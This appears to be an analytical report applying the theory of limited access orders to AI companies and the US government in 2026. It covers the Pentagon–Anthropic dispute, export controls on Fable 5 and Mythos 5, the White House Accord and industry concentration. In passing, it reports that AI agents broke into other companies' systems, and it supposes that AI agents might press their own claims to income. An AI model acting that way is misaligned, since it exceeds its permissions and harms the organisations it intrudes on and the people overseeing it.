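The main obstacle to applying the theory to AI companies is that they command no armies. Natural states included unarmed elites such as bishops and merchants, but the coalition existed to stop its armed members from fighting. In a country where the elected government controls the only army, nobody needs AI rents as a reason to stay peaceful. A protected AI company there would be more like the East India Company, which governments in London valued for its money and did not fear. The comparison changes if a company can switch off systems that the army or the electricity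 grid depends on, because it could then coerce others without soldiers.

Automated weapons raise a different problem, because they could remove the need to share. In the bargaining condition from Hall's slides, a faction keeps the peace if its share of the rents is worth at least p·R − c, the amount it expects from a fight. The following numbers are illustrative. Let the rents be worth 100, and suppose that faction A has automated forces that give it a 98 percent chance of winning at a cost of only 2. Fighting is then worth

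0.98 × 100 − 2 = 96

to A, so A accepts no less than 96 of the 100. If fighting also costs faction B 2, it is worth 0.02 × 100 − 2 = 0 to B, and B can do no better than take what A leaves. The two sides can still keep the peace, but almost all of the rent goes to A. Most of the change comes from A's greater strength. With even odds and the same low cost, A would hold out for only 48.

North, Wallis and Weingast assume that another rival always appears, an assumption that machines able to find and defeat each new rival would also undermine. AI could also weaken the third doorstep condition, political control of the military, because a government with enough AI income would not need the money that merchants and banks might withhold.

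AI's dependence on physical infrastructure, however, strengthens B's bargaining position. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few factories and on ASML's machines. B may therefore be able to destroy much of what A hopes to gain, even if B has no realistic chance of winning. If this raises A's cost of fighting from 2 to 40, a fight is worth only 58 to A, and A would accept any share of at least 58.

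A does not have to give B the other 42, because fighting is still worth nothing to B. How much B gets depends on how they bargain. Suppose they split equally whatever they save by not fighting. When fighting costs each of them 2, they save 4 and B receives 2. When it costs A 40 and B still 2, they save 42 and B receives 21.

B gets this larger share only if A believes that B would carry out its threat even though B would gain nothing by doing so, and only if A cannot avoid the damage. If A could seize the data centres intact or run copies of the model somewhere safe, A would still lose little and B's position would remain weak.

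### Whether markets and elections would prevent it

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think pessimists pay too little attention to how markets and democracies respond to concentrated power. Much of their reply concerns *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues that also compares AI income with oil.

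Goldstein and Salib, writing about the first owners of resources in space, argue that an early lead in a market seldom lasts. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. The owner of a resource does not own every new idea for using it, and if the owner demands too high a price, others will look for a substitute. If markets are too slow, a democracy can break up the company, as the United States did with Standard Oil. The same reasoning applies to AI as long as outsiders can still produce the next invention. It is less convincing if AI does most of the inventing and the leading company has the best AI.

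Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi used the term "rentier state" for a government that lives mainly on income from abroad and needs few people to collect it. Goldstein and Salib argue that domestic AI owners could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production, so the government would still need their cooperation. This assumes that most of the income comes from inside the country, while Ball notes that the American data-centre boom depends on customers around the world. A government that depends on only a handful of owners also has a reason to protect their privileges. Goldstein and Salib answer that even if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could elect a government that would tax or expropriate it.

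They also don't accept that leaders will stop fearing the public. New technology could give ordinary people access to powerful weapons. AI agents might also have goals of their own, and if they owned little, they might demand a share of the income. In the bargaining example, A would then be less sure of its forces, and its chance of winning could be well below 98 percent. That would give A a reason to share again, though perhaps with its machines rather than with other people.

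Goldstein and Salib are right only if elections continue to decide who controls the army and the tax system, even when the government relies on the company it may have to break up. Carvalho's merger of companies and state requires the leading companies to hold off competitors for years and officials to prefer a few partners to many. Elites could stop needing people, as some fear, even without a monopoly, since a hundred competing AI companies could replace workers as completely as one could. But machines would have to replace nearly all workers, and probably soldiers as well, before voters secured a share of the income.

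Goldstein and Salib recognise that democracy could work very differently depending on who owns AI, and they list possibilities from government ownership to AI agents that own themselves. If AI is privately owned, they think it is unclear how much it matters whether few or many people own it. Their reply is weakest if the government owns a single dominant system, because the state would collect the rents directly and there would be no private company to break up. They cite Norway as a democracy that has stayed responsive to its citizens even though the state largely controls its oil wealth. But Norway still needs private companies and their workers to extract the oil.

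## Whether US control of advanced AI resembles a limited access order

North, Wallis and Weingast wrote about whole societies and offered no test for a single industry, so this report adapts their theory into the four questions below.

- Do officials give permission to named parties, or to anyone who meets a general rule?
- Can they withdraw it at will?
- Can outsiders form rival organisations?
- Does sharing the rents restrain people who could otherwise use force?

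Only the claim about force is specific to the theory, since an unfair licensing office in an open access order could also play favourites and shut out newcomers. A case that doesn't fit that claim is therefore at most a partial match. The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 provide four cases.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make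 it supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly afterwards, which it said included the safety terms Anthropic had wanted. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies in its classified systems, and Anthropic was not among them.

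The Pentagon's stated reason was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government did not rebut this evidence in the California case.

The Pentagon had used two different statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She struck down one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing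 an essential contract term, not for the company's views on regulating AI. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The wording of the statutes may explain part of the split. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers sabotage by "any person". Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but do not let it forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

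Any customer may decline to buy, and an army has good reasons to want weapons and analysts' tools that do what its commanders ask. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground, arguing that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic is harder to defend as a purchasing decision, since it would have covered dealings that had nothing to do with the military. The ban came close to how a natural state punishes a member who breaks with the coalition, but a court stopped it.

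Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's annual rate of revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $47 billion in May. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, which limited the damage. Even so, Anthropic more than tripled its sales while the president was publicly trying to punish it, so it does not depend on his favour as a medieval merchant did.

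### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing system, although Ball thinks it created one in effect. Anthropic let officials see its new models before releasing them on 9 June. The public received Fable 5, and a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure received the less restricted Mythos 5.

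Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

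Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The government seems to have been concerned that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and have it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

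Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the controls stayed in force for all other organisations and that Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, in a post that Bove (2026) quotes.

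This episode came closer to a personal privilege than any other event of the year. Officials wrote to one company, and for four days only those on a list could use one of the most capable models in the world. Officials also withdrew permission, with almost no notice, from a developer that had cooperated with them. But the episode lasted 18 days, which is too short for anyone to build a coalition on the resulting rents, and the government eventually restored everyone's access.

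Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it never asked a court whether Lutnick had the power he claimed. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets an answer. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access. HSF Kramer advises companies in Anthropic's position that cooperating with regulators may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice to a client, but if every company follows it, access will depend on private bargains, and courts will have few chances to set general rules.

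### GPT-5.6 and the White House Accord

In late June, news outlets reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns. Some accounts describe this as the government approving customers one by one, but HSF Kramer, summarising the reporting, does not describe it that way or identify who picked the organisations. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

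If officials did choose the customers, they were again giving permission to named parties. OpenAI's review also weakens the suspicion that the government was simply persecuting Anthropic, since OpenAI faced it despite having reached a deal with the Pentagon. The request had no published legal basis, but after the order of 12 June OpenAI had reason to think that refusing could have serious consequences.

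In the more public White House Accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed voluntary commitments with Trump. They agreed to develop what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called "robust internal controls", and to accept oversight by their boards and independent auditors who would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The government's reason was safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a September poll found that 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more critically as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

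Trump called the agreement "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The report also says that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. A natural state would also have a ruler, a few rich organisations, gifts and a promise of protection. But nothing in the reported terms gives the six companies an exclusive right or stops another company from releasing a model. The Accord would matter more for competition if it became law, because large companies can spread the cost of audits over far more sales than a newcomer can. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering that option.

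*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the huge investments AI now requires give the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A company that has spent billions of dollars on data centres could lose a lot from an unfavourable rule or a cheap competitor. But an interest in capture doesn't mean a company will achieve it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for more regulation of powerful models. A company might do this to shut out rivals or because it is worried about safety.

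### How concentrated the industry is

Outsiders can form rivals only if they can get what they need to build and sell a model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which American competition authorities also use. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's market share, multiplied by 10,000. Four equal companies give 4 × 0.25² × 10,000 = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

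| Stage | Leading share | Index | Number of equal competitors that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
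| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the index. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors themselves, but one company supplies about 86 percent of them, and the square of that share alone would put the index near 7,400.

Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small participants that his sources lump together, so his method tends to understate concentration slightly. A bigger weakness is that the figure for models comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. People use such a service partly to switch between models, so its traffic probably looks more competitive than the whole market.

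On these figures, the companies that sell AI models face far more competition than their suppliers do. American politicians did not create most of the monopolies further up the supply chain, and they do not control all of them. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, so the threat is losing the supply altogether. Several governments can use these chokepoints to exclude people, but no single coalition controls them all.

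To close the market, the US government would have to deal with China's AI industry. Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, against 68 from American developers. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. Duffy notes that Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei rather than Nvidia. Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in 90 minutes, but neither he nor a model's developer can recall copies that people have already downloaded. He could perhaps forbid American companies to use them. A ban on Chinese models would be easy to justify on security grounds and would also raise every American developer's rents.

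The availability of rivals is also evidence against the merger of companies and state that Carvalho fears, and it gives some support to Goldstein and Salib's confidence in markets. However, even when many rivals appear, they still need processors, and a handful of companies and governments decide who gets them.

### Whether anyone needs paying to keep the peace

None of the four cases involves rents that keep people from fighting. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences", and Anthropic hired lawyers. The companies pay for influence and bargain over contracts, much as the East India Company did in London, but officials need not buy them off to prevent an armed revolt.

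Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the theory would fit better if the company could switch off the military's systems. The evidence in the California case was that Anthropic has no such switch, because models do not change once the military installs them and Anthropic cannot access them. The appeals court instead stressed that a model can refuse a task because of how its maker trained it. Such refusals can frustrate a commander, but a supplier cannot use them to threaten the government at a moment of its choosing, and the military can test a model for refusals before relying on it.

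The military's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power. American forces used Claude in a bombing campaign against Iran that began within hours of the designation, and the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace it. An official had earlier complained to Axios that disentangling the company's tools would be painful. A government has to offer more to keep a supplier that is harder to replace, but the Pentagon had other suppliers ready and chose to punish Anthropic while negotiating with it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the under secretary who had written the case for it told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close". The Pentagon was a strong customer bargaining erratically, and it did not look much like a ruler buying peace from someone who might fight him.

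### Ordinary licensing or political privilege

Open access orders also restrict medicines, explosives and nuclear materials, sometimes urgently and in secret. A defender of the June order could fairly say that the government did the same with a dangerous new product. In April, Anthropic itself had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters to companies that export chips to China, often before it issues public rules. The controls on Fable and Mythos also ended soon after Anthropic promised better security, as one would expect if security was the real concern.

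However, such letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, but this one covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's actions as company-specific and their extension to AI models as unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection with the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Commerce could have ended this speculation by publicly explaining what threat it saw, what steps would remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same restrictions.

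The way officials make decisions could show whether they are licensing AI companies or granting them privileges. Under ordinary licensing, officials publish a standard before they apply it, treat models with similar test results alike, give reasons for refusals, and let an independent body review their decisions. New companies can apply on the same terms as old ones. A privilege depends on who is asking, so its holder can lose it after a public quarrel even if the product has not changed. The Pentagon's designation looks more like the loss of a privilege in Judge Lin's account of the facts and more like a contract dispute in Judge Katsas's. The June order falls between licensing and privilege, because the danger was plausible but the government published neither a standard nor its reasons.

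The executive order of 2 June calls for benchmarks to identify which models need review, but officials had published no standards or procedures by the end of that month. Once they publish them, outsiders could compare decisions with test results. If the administration's critics and its donors receive the same treatment for equally risky models, that would be strong evidence of ordinary licensing. If donors get faster approval for such models, or the government keeps relying on private letters and lists of approved customers, the case for calling access to advanced AI a political privilege would be much stronger.
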